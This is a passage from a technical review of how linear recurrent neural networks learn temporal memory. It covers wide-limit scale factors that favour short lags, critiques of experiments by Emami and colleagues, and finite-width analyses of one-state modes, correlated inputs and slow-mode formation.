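The bound falls with every lag, but the actual factor can rise at first, because the bound replaces the growing number j with the full sequence length T. With nu_W = 0.9 and T = 20, the bound falls from 22 at lag 1 to 10.5 at lag 8, while the actual factor rises from 2.8 to 4.7. For any nu_W below 1, the geometric decay eventually outweighs the growth in j. The preference for short lags therefore applies to lags well beyond -1/ln nu_W, which is 0.8 steps for nu_W = 0.3, 9.5 for 0.9 and 99.5 for 0.99.

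The rise comes entirely from training W. If W stays fixed and only F and V learn, the factor is (nu_C + nu_F) nu_W^j, which never rises for a stable network. When W learns too, a change in W can affect the coefficient in more places at longer lags, and with nu_W near 1 this outweighs the shrinking of the signal. The rise also depends on nu_F and nu_C. With nu_F = nu_C = 1, the factor rises between lag 0 and lag 1 only if nu_W exceeds 0.5, but with nu_F = nu_C = 2 it rises for every positive nu_W.

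Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar dependence in networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. On sequences of 100 steps, slightly lowering the scale of the recurrent weights made the kernel mostly sensitive to the last inputs, and slightly raising it made the kernel mostly sensitive to the first ones.

### How long each lag takes to learn

Emami and colleagues limit how far training can move a coefficient. In the wide limit, after ℓ steps of gradient descent with a small enough learning rate,

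‖L_j(ℓ) - L_j(0)‖ ≤ B_2 rho_j η ℓ

where B_2 depends on the data and the initial error but not on the lag. The reason is short. Each step changes L_j by η rho_j times the derivative of the error with respect to L_j. If the learning rate is small enough, the training error never grows, which keeps this derivative below a fixed limit, and ℓ steps can add up to no more than ℓ times the largest one. The published proof takes a different route and assumes that a certain matrix has norm at most 1. That matrix is not symmetric, so its norm can exceed 1 even for tiny learning rates, but the argument above gives the same bound with a slightly different constant.

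Emami and colleagues conclude that the recurrence is biased towards systems with short memory unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the lag. The bound supports this when nu_W is well below 1. However, it only limits how fast learning can be, and at nu_W = 0.9 it allows lag 8 to move faster than lag 0.

For white-noise inputs, the learning time at each lag can be calculated exactly. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, the training set is very large, and the error is half the mean squared difference between the final output and a target produced by a filter L*. The error is then half the sum of the squared differences between L_j and L*_j, and no term involves two lags. Each difference is multiplied by 1 - η rho_j at each step, where η is the learning rate, so the learning time is proportional to 1/rho_j. With a learning rate of 0.01, the number of steps needed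 to halve the difference is as follows.

| Lag | nu_W = 0.3 | nu_W = 0.9 | nu_W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 330,000 | 15 | 6 |
| 20 | 29 billion | 24 | 3 |

If the error counts every output of a length-T sequence equally, long lags take longer to learn for another reason. Only the last T - j outputs have an input from j steps earlier, so the learning time at lag j grows by a factor of T/(T - j). For T = 20, this doubles the time at lag 10. The same slowdown occurs in a plain convolution.

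When inputs are correlated over time, the coefficient at one lag affects how fast the network learns the coefficient at another. Suppose that only lags 0 and 5 matter, that the target copies the input from five steps back, and that the current input has a correlation of 0.6 with that older one. At nu_W = 0.3, the coefficient at lag 0 learns 44 times as fast as the one at lag 5. It quickly rises to nearly 0.6, because the current input partly substitutes for the older one, and this removes 36% of the error. The coefficient at lag 5 then grows slowly while the one at lag 0 returns to zero. Because less error remains to drive it, the coefficient at lag 5 takes about 1.6 times as long to learn as it would with independent inputs. Outside the wide limit, Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, also find that a network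 learns to keep less when the current input resembles the previous one.

### When several filters fit the data

Often the training data do not determine the filter, and several filters fit them equally well. The scale factors then influence the final result as well as the speed. In the equivalent convolution, gradient descent changes the parameters θ_j only along directions that affect the training outputs. If it reaches zero error, it therefore ends at the solution closest to its starting point. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) uses the same rule for networks that train only their output weights. Because θ_j = L_j/√rho_j, the closest solution is the filter that fits the data with the smallest value of

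|L_0 - L_0^0|^2/rho_0 + |L_1 - L_1^0|^2/rho_1 + |L_2 - L_2^0|^2/rho_2 + ...

where L_j^0 is the coefficient before training. A change at a lag with a small scale factor is expensive, so training avoids it if another lag can do the same job.

For example, suppose the model is trained only on its final output, the current input and the one five steps back are always equal, and all other inputs are zero. If the target equals the current input, any filter with L_0 + L_5 = 1 fits the data. Training from a zero filter divides this total between the two lags in proportion to their scale factors.

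| Model | L_0 | L_5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolution | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wide recurrence, nu_W = 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Wide recurrence, nu_W = 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Wide recurrence, nu_W = 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The recurrence that starts with nu_W = 0.3 predicts the target almost entirely from the current input. The one that starts with 0.9 is trained on the same data but relies mostly on the older input. If the two inputs later differ, the models will make different predictions.

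The formula also shows that the random starting filter does not disappear after training. If every training input at some lag is zero, the coefficient at that lag keeps its initial value. At nu_W = 0.9, that value has a standard deviation of 0.59 at lag 10, large enough to noticeably affect the output for a sequence with a nonzero input there.

### What the theorem assumes

The result holds for a fixed sequence length and an infinite number of states. In practice, recurrences have a finite number of states, n, and often process sequences much longer than n. In *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, Seleznova (2026) calculated the exact expected mean square of the entries of A^j x for complex Gaussian matrices with nu_W = 1 and inputs of variance 1. The derivation of the scale factors assumes this quantity is 1. In Seleznova's formula it is close to 1 for lags far below √n, but it is 1.04 at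 a lag of √n, 1.81 at 2√n and about 10 at 3√n. For 1,000 states, these lags are about 32, 63 and 95. The growth is at least as fast for real matrices. In *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences*, Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth to the largest eigenvalue, which at finite width is typically slightly above 1. The formula rho_j = j + 2 is therefore unreliable at lags of several times √n or more.

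At small nu_W, a finite state causes a different problem. The theorem requires the weights to stay near their starting values, but learning a lag with a tiny scale factor takes large changes. For nu_W = 0.3 and 1,000 states, raising L_10 from 0 to 1 along the initial gradient would change A by a matrix of norm about 0.67, which exceeds the magnitude of A's largest eigenvalue, 0.55. The kernel approximation would fail long before that. By this rough estimate, the number of states needed to learn lag j is well above 1/(j^2 nu_W^j), which is about 1,700 for lag 10 and 70 million for lag 20. A wide recurrence may thus match the convolution closely until it learns the long lags, then depart from it.

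Keeping the weights near their starting values requires both a large width and dividing the output by √n. If the model divides by n instead, raising L_0 by 1 in the example with 10,000 states requires changing each v_i by 0.5 f_i rather than 0.005 f_i, and the scale factors change during training however large n is. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) studies a scaling of this kind. The tangent kernel at the start still approaches a fixed function as the width grows, but it stays constant during training only if another parameter, which controls how far the weights have to move, also goes to zero. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, 2026) likewise find that infinitely wide recurrent networks with a smaller read-out learn new internal representations. If the training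 signal is strong enough, one eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix separates from the rest. But under the scaling of Emami and colleagues, the change in A has a norm of order 1/√n, which is too small to create such an eigenvalue. The filter there changes through many tiny coordinated adjustments, and the time constants stay almost the same.

The theorem also assumes full-batch gradient descent with small steps. How small depends on nu_W. If there is a single training sequence in which every input is 1, and only the final output counts towards the error, the output changes at a speed proportional to the sum of all the scale factors, and training diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by this sum. For a sequence of 100 steps, the limit is 0.41 at nu_W = 0.3 and 0.0004 at nu_W = 1. The theorem doesn't cover optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's update by the size of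 its recent gradients, because the sum of squared derivatives then no longer gives the speed at which a coefficient moves.

The general theorems on wide networks that Emami and colleagues rely on also have a more technical condition, which fails in the linear case: the kernel matrix of all the training outputs must have no zero eigenvalue. One of their experiments uses 50 sequences of 10 steps with scalar inputs, which gives 500 training outputs, but the filter has only 10 coefficients, so the kernel matrix has rank at most 10. The conclusion should still hold, because the zero eigenvalues belong to combinations of outputs that changing the filter cannot affect.

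The separation of the lags depends on the dense Gaussian start. Suppose A is diagonal with eigenvalues spread evenly between 0 and 1, every entry of B is 1, and only the read-out learns. The kernel between lags j and k is the average of a^(j+k) over the eigenvalues a, which is 1/(j + k + 1). A training step on lag 10 that raises L_10 by 1 also raises L_9 by 1.05 and L_0 by 1.9, so a single scale factor per lag no longer describes the training. If the eigenvalues are instead complex, with angles spread evenly around the circle, the averages for different lags cancel and the separation returns.

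## Experiments on the predicted preference for short lags

Emami and colleagues tested their theorem on three artificial tasks and one set of brain recordings. Each time they trained a linear recurrence and its equivalent convolution, whose coefficients change at rates set by the scale factors rho_j. On two of the tasks they also trained an ordinary, unscaled convolution, which stores each lag coefficient directly. Its scale factor is 1 at every lag, so it has no preference for short lags. If the theorem describes real networks, the first two models should behave alike and differ from the third.

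### Matching training curves

In the basic test, a large network, the student, learns to imitate a small random network, the teacher, which generates the data. The teacher was a linear recurrence with four states, one input and one output, drawn with nu_W = 0.3 and nu_F = nu_C = 1. The student had 1,000 states and started from the same variances. Emami and colleagues generated 50 training and 50 test sequences of 10 steps each, adding noise with a hundredth of the signal's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB). They trained the student and the scaled convolution for 1,000 passes through the data, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001. The two models' error curves coincided on both the training and test data.

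The agreement mostly concerns the first few lags. A teacher drawn with nu_W = 0.3 tends to have a short memory. By the wide-limit formula, lags 0 to 2 account for 97% of the sum of its expected squared coefficients, and with four states the share should be only somewhat lower. The students learn little beyond those lags, since the coefficient at lag 9 moves about 3,200 times more slowly than at lag 0. Two models could therefore have different coefficients at lag 9 and still have indistinguishable error curves. Comparing the learned coefficients lag by lag would be a stricter test.

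The theorem assumes infinitely many states, so Emami and colleagues also compared students with 10, 40 and 200 states, using a teacher with 20. The gap between each student and its scaled convolution shrank as the student grew, and at 200 states their training curves almost matched. They conclude that the theory should apply to networks with more than about 200 states.

That conclusion depends on which lags a task needs. By the rough estimate from the previous section, learning a lag within the range of the theory at nu_W = 0.3 takes well over 16 states for lag 5, well over 93 for lag 7 and well over 1,700 for lag 10. Emami and colleagues do not give nu_W for the width experiment, but if it was also 0.3, the estimate predicts a close match at 200 states for a task that needs only the first few lags. A task that needs lag 10 could still produce a large gap.

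### Learning a delay

The delay experiment tests the models on a task that conflicts with their predicted preference for short lags. Emami and colleagues delayed the target by an increasing number of steps and measured the test error of all three models after training. The recurrence had 1,000 states, 15 inputs and one output, and there were only 10 training and 10 test sequences, each 20 steps long. They write the target as y_t = x_{t-τ}, where τ is the delay, but one output cannot equal 15 inputs. The target was probably the delayed output of a linear recurrence, as they also describe it.

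The errors of the recurrence and the scaled convolution rose together as the delay grew, while the error of the unscaled convolution hardly changed. Emami's dissertation, *Asymptotics of Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), includes the same experiments and plots delays from 0 to 7 steps. Though these delays are short, the scale factors at nu_W = 0.3 already differ greatly over this range. The table shows how long gradient descent takes to learn the coefficient at each lag for white-noise inputs, relative to lag 0 in the same model.

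| Lag | Recurrence, nu_W = 0.3 | Recurrence, nu_W = 0.9 | Unscaled convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 7 | 361 | 0.43 | 1 |

Emami and colleagues reused the models from the first test, presumably with nu_W = 0.3. At nu_W = 0.9, the same theory predicts that the recurrence learns every delay from 1 to 7 faster than no delay. The rise in error therefore supports the scale factors at one starting variance, but it does not show that linear recurrences in general have trouble with a seven-step delay.

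The small data set also matters. Ten sequences of 20 steps give 200 training outputs, too few to determine all 300 coefficients of a filter with 15 inputs and 20 lags. The unscaled convolution spreads its learning over all 300, while the recurrence concentrates on the 60 coefficients at lags 0 to 3, which 200 outputs can determine fairly well. This explains why the recurrence did better than the unscaled convolution when the delay was short. The unscaled convolution's error changed slightly at the longest delays, which Emami and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of usable data. With a delay of seven, only 13 of the 20 outputs in each sequence depend on any input.

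### Bias and variance

In their conference slides, Emami and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains on average because the training method steers the filter away from the right answer. Variance is the error from fitting the noise in a particular training set. The recurrence has low variance but high bias on long delays, while the unscaled convolution has high variance.

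The trade is easy to calculate for one coefficient. Suppose the inputs are white noise with variance 1, the noise on the outputs has variance s, and there are N training outputs, with N large. Fitting the coefficient completely gives its true value L plus a random error of variance s/N. If training starts from zero and stops after covering a fraction f of the distance, the expected squared error is

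(1 - f)^2 L^2 + f^2 s/N

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. Leaving the coefficient at zero is better than learning it fully whenever L^2 is smaller than s/N. Ignoring long lags therefore helps if the true coefficients at those lags are small or there is little data.

For example, suppose the true filter is 0.5^j over 15 lags and the noise variance is 1. One model learns all 15 coefficients, and another learns only lags 0 to 3 and leaves the rest at zero. Their expected errors, excluding the noise in the test outputs, are as follows.

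| Training outputs | All 15 lags | Lags 0 to 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0056 |

Ignoring the long lags cuts the error by more than two thirds with 100 outputs, but makes it almost four times as large with 10,000. If the true filter were instead a single 1 at lag 7, the model that ignores the long lags would have an error above 1 however much data it had.

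The wide recurrence makes this cut gradually. Suppose training stops when the coefficient at lag 0 has covered 99% of the distance to its target. At nu_W = 0.3, the coefficients at lags 2, 4 and 7 have by then covered 83%, 25% and about 1%, respectively. Summed over all 15 lags, the fractions come to 3.7, compared with nearly 15 for an unscaled convolution that has reached 99% at every lag.

The scale factors resemble a prior in Bayesian statistics, a belief about the parameters held before seeing the data. Emami notes that adding a prior to an estimator generally lowers its variance and raises its bias. In a wide recurrence, the prior would be that the coefficient at lag j probably lies within a distance of its starting value proportional to the square root of rho_j. It helps when it is roughly right, and enough data can correct it when it is wrong.

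### Predicting movement from neural recordings

Emami and colleagues then looked for the same tradeoff in real data. A macaque moved a handle to position a cursor on a series of random targets, while electrodes recorded 52 neurons in its primary somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain that receives touch and similar sensations. The data came from a single 51-minute recording. The models predicted movement in the x and y directions from the neurons' firing rates over 15 time steps. The recurrence had 1,000 states, with nu_W = 0.3 and nu_F = nu_C = 1.

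A recurrence of this size has about 1,054,000 parameters if it predicts both directions, and the corresponding convolution has only 1,560. The theory still predicts that a lack of data hurts the recurrence less, because the recurrence learns only a few lags quickly. If the number of parameters determined the variance, a lack of data should have hurt the recurrence far more.

Emami and colleagues trained the models once on the whole recording and once on 4.5 minutes of it. The table shows the fraction of the variance in movement that each model explains on test data (R^2).

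| Data | Direction | Recurrence | Scaled convolution | Unscaled convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 minutes | x | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.657 |
| 51 minutes | y | 0.591 | 0.586 | 0.603 |
| 4.5 minutes | x | 0.604 | 0.605 | 0.586 |
| 4.5 minutes | y | 0.426 | 0.423 | 0.392 |

The ranking of the two models reverses with less data, as the trade-off predicts. With the whole recording, the unscaled convolution outperforms the recurrence by about 0.01 in both x and y. With 4.5 minutes, it does worse by 0.019 in x and 0.034 in y.

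The advantage with plentiful data is too small to be strong evidence. In the y direction, the unscaled convolution beats the recurrence by 0.012, but the recurrence and the scaled convolution differ by 0.005 even though they should be equal in theory. The result with scarce data is clearer, because those two models differ by at most 0.002 there.

However, the shorter recording also reduced the number of gradient steps. Emami and colleagues used batches of 128 sequences, and the plots for both data sets run to 70 passes through the data, so a recording eleven times shorter gives about one eleventh as many steps. At equal learning rates, the recurrence learns twice as fast as the unscaled convolution at lag 0 and 1.6 times as fast at lag 1. If the runs on 4.5 minutes ended before the unscaled convolution had finished learning these lags, slow learning would explain part of its deficit, and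 variance would explain less. Training that model for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would separate the two explanations.

The recurrence and the scaled convolution stayed close to each other throughout training on both data sets. This agreement is more impressive because the models were trained on mini-batches, while the theorem covers only full-batch gradient descent.

### Limits of the tests

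The stated sequence lengths in the experiments are at most 20 steps, and every stated value of nu_W is 0.3. The theory's most distinctive predictions are for other settings. At nu_W = 0.9, for example, a wide recurrence should learn a delay of seven steps more easily than a delay of one, and the opposite result would count against the formula. The delay experiment at nu_W = 0.3 can't distinguish the exact formula from a looser claim that recurrences prefer recent inputs, since both predict that the error rises with the delay. The close match with the scaled convolution is better evidence for the formula, but only at one starting variance.

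Emami and colleagues mention no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars for any of the four experiments. This matters most for the delay test, where the result could depend on which 10 training sequences they drew. In another chapter of the dissertation, Emami compares recurrent networks over 30 random teachers, so repeating the small synthetic tests would have been feasible.

All four experiments also use linear recurrences. The dissertation adds a theorem for nonlinear recurrences whose state contracts by at least a factor r < 1 at each time step when training starts. After ℓ training steps, the effect of an input on an output j time steps later is at most a constant times ℓ r^j. As in the linear case, this is only an upper bound, and the dissertation does not test it experimentally.

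### Related experiments

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the three-way comparison, at nu_W = 0.3 or any other value. Several other studies test parts of the theory, and *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks* (Proca, Dominé and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference for recent inputs in a different training regime.

Alemohammad and colleagues measured the tangent kernel of a random recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units and found that it closely matched the infinite-width formula on sequences of two and three steps. They also built predictors directly from the limiting kernel, which did better overall than ordinary trained recurrent networks on 56 real data sets. If trained networks always behaved like their wide limit, the two should have scored about the same. But the trained networks were nonlinear and the study did not measure which lags they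 used, so the result provides little evidence about the scale factors.

Seleznova simulated the network at the start of training with 100,000 random draws. The size of the state followed the exact finite-width formula for complex weights and grew faster for real ones. For 1,000 states and a lag of 20, the formula exceeds the infinite-width value by only 0.7%, so the experiments of Emami and colleagues, which used 1,000 states, are well within the range where the infinite-width description of the starting network is accurate. Seleznova leaves open the effect of long sequences on training, and in particular the length at which the tangent kernel stops being a good guide.

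*The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) measured the effective rank over time of the kernel for recurrent networks with 32 to 5,632 hidden units. This rank is roughly the number of independent temporal patterns that a gradient step can change. It rose and then levelled off near 40 as the network grew. The wide limit implies such a plateau for a linear recurrence, because the scale factors, and so the number of lags that learn quickly, do not depend on the width. The paper attributes the plateau to the network's dynamics and the task's inputs and does not compare it with the formula for rho_j.

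## What networks of ordinary width learn to remember

In the wide limit, training changes the transition matrix A so little that each lag coefficient moves at its own fixed rate. In a network of ordinary width, A can change a lot, which alters all the coefficients from lag 1 onwards together and makes the rates vary during training.

A recurrence with a single state shows the effect. If its input weight is a, its transition weight b and its output weight c, the coefficient at lag j is c b^j a. With a = c = 1, raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the filter as follows.

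| | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 5 | Lag 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.0010 |
| b = 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.078 | 0.0060 |

Raising b by a fifth raises the coefficient at lag 1 by a fifth and the one at lag 10 about sixfold. Gradient descent also changes the lags together. At a = c = 1 and b = 0.5, if a small step to correct an error at lag 1 raises that coefficient by 0.01, it also raises the one at lag 0 by 0.0067 and the one at lag 2 by 0.0083. In the wide limit, both side effects vanish.

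### Three numbers per task direction

Proca and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a larger linear recurrence behaves like a collection of these one-state networks. They train on sequences of T steps and compare only the last output with a target. The inputs are independent, with variance 1. The task must split into separate directions, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. These directions must be the same at every lag, and the network's matrices must start aligned with them. Gradient descent with very small steps then keeps the directions separate, and each has its own a, b and c.

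The alignment assumption is the most artificial. *Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning* (Williams, Payeur and Lajoie, 2026) tested it by training networks from small random weights on targets made of separate exponential decays. After an initial transient, the three-number equations could describe these networks too.

For each direction, let s_T be the correlation between the target and the current input, s_{T-1} the correlation with the previous input, and so on. These are the task's demands. With independent inputs, s_{T-j} is also the ideal coefficient at lag j, so the error is half the sum over all lags of

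(s_{T-j} - c b^j a)^2

In the gradient for a and c, the mismatch at lag j carries a factor b^j. When b is small, distant lags therefore contribute almost nothing. If b stays fixed and a = c, the product ca grows from a small starting value at the exponential rate

2 (s_T + b s_{T-1} + b^2 s_{T-2} + ...)

This growth is faster for larger demands and for more recent ones. With b = 0.5, a network starting from small weights takes eight times as long to learn a demand of 1 at lag 3 as a demand of 1 at lag 0.

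Proca and colleagues illustrate the ordering with two seven-step tasks. The demand at lag j is 1.1 × 0.5^j in the first task and 0.5 × 1.1^j in the second. The solutions use the same two numbers with their roles swapped, so the network has to learn values of the same size for both. The second task's demands add up to more than twice as much, but the network learned the first task faster because the second's largest demands are at the longest lags.

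The gradient for b has a different factor, j b^(j-1), which need not favour recent inputs. The table shows its size.

| Lag | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10^-8 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^-18 | 0.00004 | 2.7 |

At b = 0.9, an error at lag 10 changes b almost four times as much as an equal error at lag 1. The preference for recent inputs therefore depends on the recurrent weights starting small, as it does in the wide limit.

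### The penalty on memory

Expanding the square in the error gives a term that depends on the task and one that does not. The second is

(1/2) c^2 a^2 (1 - b^(2T)) / (1 - b^2)

This is half the mean square of the layer's output. Proca and colleagues call it an effective regularization term because it acts like a penalty that keeps the weights small. For ca = 1 and T = 20, the fraction is 1 at b = 0, 1.3 at b = 0.5, 5.2 at b = 0.9 and 20 at b = 1. Remembering more makes the output larger, which increases the error unless the remembered inputs help predict the target.

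If the demands shrink or grow by a constant factor from one lag to the next, a single mode can match them all and the penalty cancels out. Otherwise the network has to compromise. Suppose the target depends only on the current input and the oldest one. A convolution could learn both coefficients and leave the rest at zero, but a filter of the form c b^j a cannot. For three-step sequences, the best b stays at zero, which ignores the oldest input, until that input's demand is more than half that of the current input. It then rises gradually. For longer sequences, the best b stays at zero until the two demands are about equal and then jumps to a value above 1. The network then fits the oldest input at the expense of the current one, and its filter grows with the lag and is unstable on longer sequences.

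In the wide limit, with white-noise inputs and plenty of data, the kernel's value at every lag eventually reaches its target, however slowly. But a network with few modes may never fit a weak dependence on an old input, because doing so would add more error at other lags than it would remove.

### How far the tangent kernel moves

The theorem of Emami and colleagues requires the tangent kernel to stay constant. In a one-state recurrence, the learning speed at lag j, holding the errors at other lags at zero, is

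(a^2 + c^2) b^(2j) + j^2 a^2 c^2 b^(2j-2)

This resembles the scale factor in the wide limit, with b^2 in place of nu_W. But it contains j^2 instead of j, because the effects of changing b at the j places where it appears add up here, whereas in a wide network they point in unrelated directions. The speeds also change greatly during training. If a, b and c all start at 0.1 and the task is to add up the inputs, all three end at 1. Relative to the speed at lag 0, the speed at lag 1 rises from 0.015 to 1.5, and the speed at lag 7 rises from almost 0 to 25.

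Proca and colleagues compared the kernels of 4-state networks before and after training them to add up between 1 and 8 inputs. The kernels changed more for longer sequences. With 300 states, the kernel still changed substantially, but mainly when the starting weights were small. The starting size of the recurrent weights mattered more than that of the input and output weights.

The measured distances are approximate if Proca and colleagues computed the kernels of the networks with 300 states from the formula. That formula comes from expanding a power of a sum of two matrices with the binomial theorem, which requires the matrices to commute. They commute in aligned networks but generally not in others, and the networks with 300 states were not aligned.

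The results support one conclusion of the 2021 theory, that linear recurrences with small starting weights learn recent dependencies first, but they point to a different mechanism in networks with few states. These networks do not learn each lag at a fixed speed, and they can end up with a filter that a wide recurrence would not learn.

### Correlated inputs

Fokam and colleagues extended the three-number theory to inputs that are correlated over time. Let C_{i,k}, with two subscripts, be the covariance between the inputs at steps i and k (C alone is still the output matrix). Correlation leaves the task-dependent part of the error unchanged and alters only the penalty, which is still half the mean square of the output. If inputs k steps apart have a correlation of q^k, the penalty for ca = 1 on a long sequence is half of

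(1 + qb) / ((1 - b^2)(1 - qb))

At b = 0.6, this quantity is 1.6 for independent inputs, 2.2 for q = 0.3 and 5.2 for q = 0.9. Similar neighbouring inputs add up in the state and enlarge the output. A negative b has the opposite effect because it subtracts neighbouring inputs. At b = -0.5 and q = 0.9, the quantity is 0.5, less than for a layer with no memory.

Whether memory is worth this price depends on one comparison. Start from a layer with b = 0, which uses only the current input, and write g for the product ca. For small b, the output is approximately g (x_T + b x_{T-1}), and the part of the error that depends on the network is

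(1/2) g^2 (C_{T,T} + 2b C_{T-1,T}) - g (s_T + b s_{T-1})

At b = 0, the best g is s_T/C_{T,T}. The slope of the error with respect to b is then

g (g C_{T-1,T} - s_{T-1})

Raising b reduces the error when this slope is negative. If s_T is positive, that means

s_{T-1}/s_T > C_{T-1,T}/C_{T,T}

The memoryless layer's output has a covariance of g C_{T-1,T} with the previous input, because the current and previous inputs are correlated. Memory helps only if the target's covariance with the previous input is higher than that. Earlier inputs enter the error multiplied by b^2 or higher powers of b, so neither they nor the sequence length affects this threshold.

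Fokam and colleagues simulated training on 20-step sequences with demands of 0.6^j, so the threshold is q = 0.6. The table shows the b they obtained, the filter it implies, and the best filter without the one-state restriction.

| Correlation q | Learned b | Learned coefficients at lags 0, 1, 2 | Best coefficients at lags 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 1, 0.6, 0.36 | 1, 0.6, 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.408 | 0.86, 0.35, 0.14 | 0.90, 0.27, 0.16 |
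| 0.6 | 0.000 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.9 | -0.500 | 1.52, -0.76, 0.38 | 2.42, -0.73, -0.44 |

At q = 0.6, the network first built up some memory and then removed it. At q = 0.9, it learned to respond to changes between neighbouring inputs. Having only one state is a serious limitation at q = 0.9, where the learned filter explains only about two thirds as much of the target's variance as the best filter does.

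A second state removes the limitation. Fokam and colleagues trained two-state networks from small random weights at correlations from 0.7 to 0.9. In all 100 runs, one eigenvalue settled at 0.6 and the other at zero. The zero mode passes the current input to the output, like the direct term D in many state-space layers. The mode at 0.6 carries the past, with a time constant that does not depend on the correlation. The negative b at high correlation therefore occurs only in networks with no spare state.

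The result also depends on keeping the demands fixed as the correlation changes, which means that the function the network has to learn changes with the correlation. If the target is instead always the output of the filter 0.6^j, correlated inputs raise the demands along with the penalty. At q = 0.9, for example, s_{T-1}/s_T is 1.01, which is above the threshold. A one-state network with b = 0.6 fits this target exactly at any correlation, so correlated data alone do not make a network forget.

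### The test on real series

The threshold concerns small changes around b = 0, so a distant value of b might give a lower error before the threshold is reached. Fokam and colleagues checked this on nineteen real series from finance, weather, hydrology, sunspot records and brain recordings. They cut each series into 20-step windows, calculated the covariances, made artificial targets with demands r^j, and searched for the value of r at which the lowest-error b becomes positive. In all nineteen series, this value matched the predicted threshold to within 0.00015. In six other series, with strong cycles or extreme persistence, the lowest-error b became positive before the predicted threshold. The table shows three series from each group.

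| Series | Predicted threshold | Observed switch |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange-rate volatility | 0.1438 | 0.1439 |
| Sunspots | 0.9190 | 0.9190 |
| Brain recording (EEG, channel AF3) | 0.9828 | 0.9828 |
| Carbon dioxide, seasonal | 0.698 | 0.550 |
| Solar radiation, hourly | 0.943 | 0.863 |
| Mississippi flow, raw daily record | 0.9986 | 0.9964 |

For the carbon dioxide series, the best b jumps from -0.37 to 0.88 at the switch. A network trained from small weights would probably miss the better solution at 0.88, because training follows the slope near b = 0, and that slope changes sign only at the threshold.

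This test uses real inputs but synthetic targets, and Fokam and colleagues found the switch by minimizing the error formula, without training networks on the series. The test shows that the threshold is accurate for many realistic covariances, but it doesn't measure how much memory a network would learn on an actual forecasting task.

### Learning one slow mode

Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) study how long memory forms during training in *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks*, the first version of the integration study mentioned earlier. They use a continuous-time linear recurrence whose state decays at rate 1 unless the recurrent weights counteract the decay. The input is white noise, and the target is a leaky running total in which an input from time t ago is multiplied by e^(-w* t). A smaller w* requires a longer memory. All weights are initially drawn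 from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

With small σ, learning has two stages. First, the input and output vectors grow and turn towards each other, and the recurrent matrix gains a component along their common direction. One eigenvalue then leaves the disk that contains the others. The time this takes grows only with -ln σ. For w* = 0.2, their formula gives 1.9 units of training time at σ = 0.1 and 6.1 at σ = 0.0001.

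In the second stage, two numbers describe the network, the size u of the input and output vectors and the decay rate w of the new mode. The filter is u^2 e^(-wt), with w starting near 1 and falling to w*. Its rate of change is

u^2 (u^2/(2w^2) - 2/(w + w*)^2)

If u is fixed at 1 and w* is close to zero, this becomes -3/(2w^2), so the decay rate falls faster as it gets smaller. It reaches zero after a time of 2(1 - σ)^3/9, in line with the cubic scaling that Bordelon and colleagues report. The same equations also produce the long plateaus followed by sudden improvement that earlier studies observed in recurrent networks.

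The finite learning time is compatible with the curse of memory, in which learning a bump at a distant lag takes exponentially long, because the targets differ. An exponential filter's values at long lags follow from its values at short ones, so errors at short lags already push the mode in the right direction. These errors give no such guidance when the target is a separate bump at a distant lag.

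Williams and colleagues report a related effect. When the target is made of separate exponentials, training that sends the error back only one step has the same stable solutions as training with the full gradient, so it can still learn the correct long memory.

In practice, gradient descent also takes finite steps, and a slow mode makes the error surface sharply curved. At the solution, the curvature with respect to w is 1/(2w*^3), so a constant learning rate must be below 4w*^3. Dividing the learning time by this limit gives at least 1/(18w*^3) steps, or about 56 for w* = 0.1 and 56,000 for w* = 0.01. The number of steps grows with the cube of the time constant, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

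With larger starting weights, the network may not need a new mode. The starting eigenvalues fill a disk of radius σ, and training can combine the existing modes if the target's eigenvalue 1 - w* lies inside it. In one example with σ = 0.98 and 1 - w* = 0.7, the eigenvalues did not visibly move. Bordelon and colleagues prove that, when only the output weights learn in an infinitely wide network, an exponential target is learnable only if w* lies between 1 - σ and 1 + σ. For σ = 0.7, that allows time constants up to 3.3. Their experiments suggest that, when all the weights learn, a target far outside this range forces the network to form a new mode. The wide-limit account therefore fits best when the starting network already covers the time constants the task requires.

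They also trained networks to reproduce a decaying oscillation, which requires a pair of complex eigenvalues. A two-state model closely matched a network with 250 states, but only when that network started with two eigenvalues already outside the disk. Otherwise, the path of the eigenvalues depended strongly on σ.

### The data a distant lag requires

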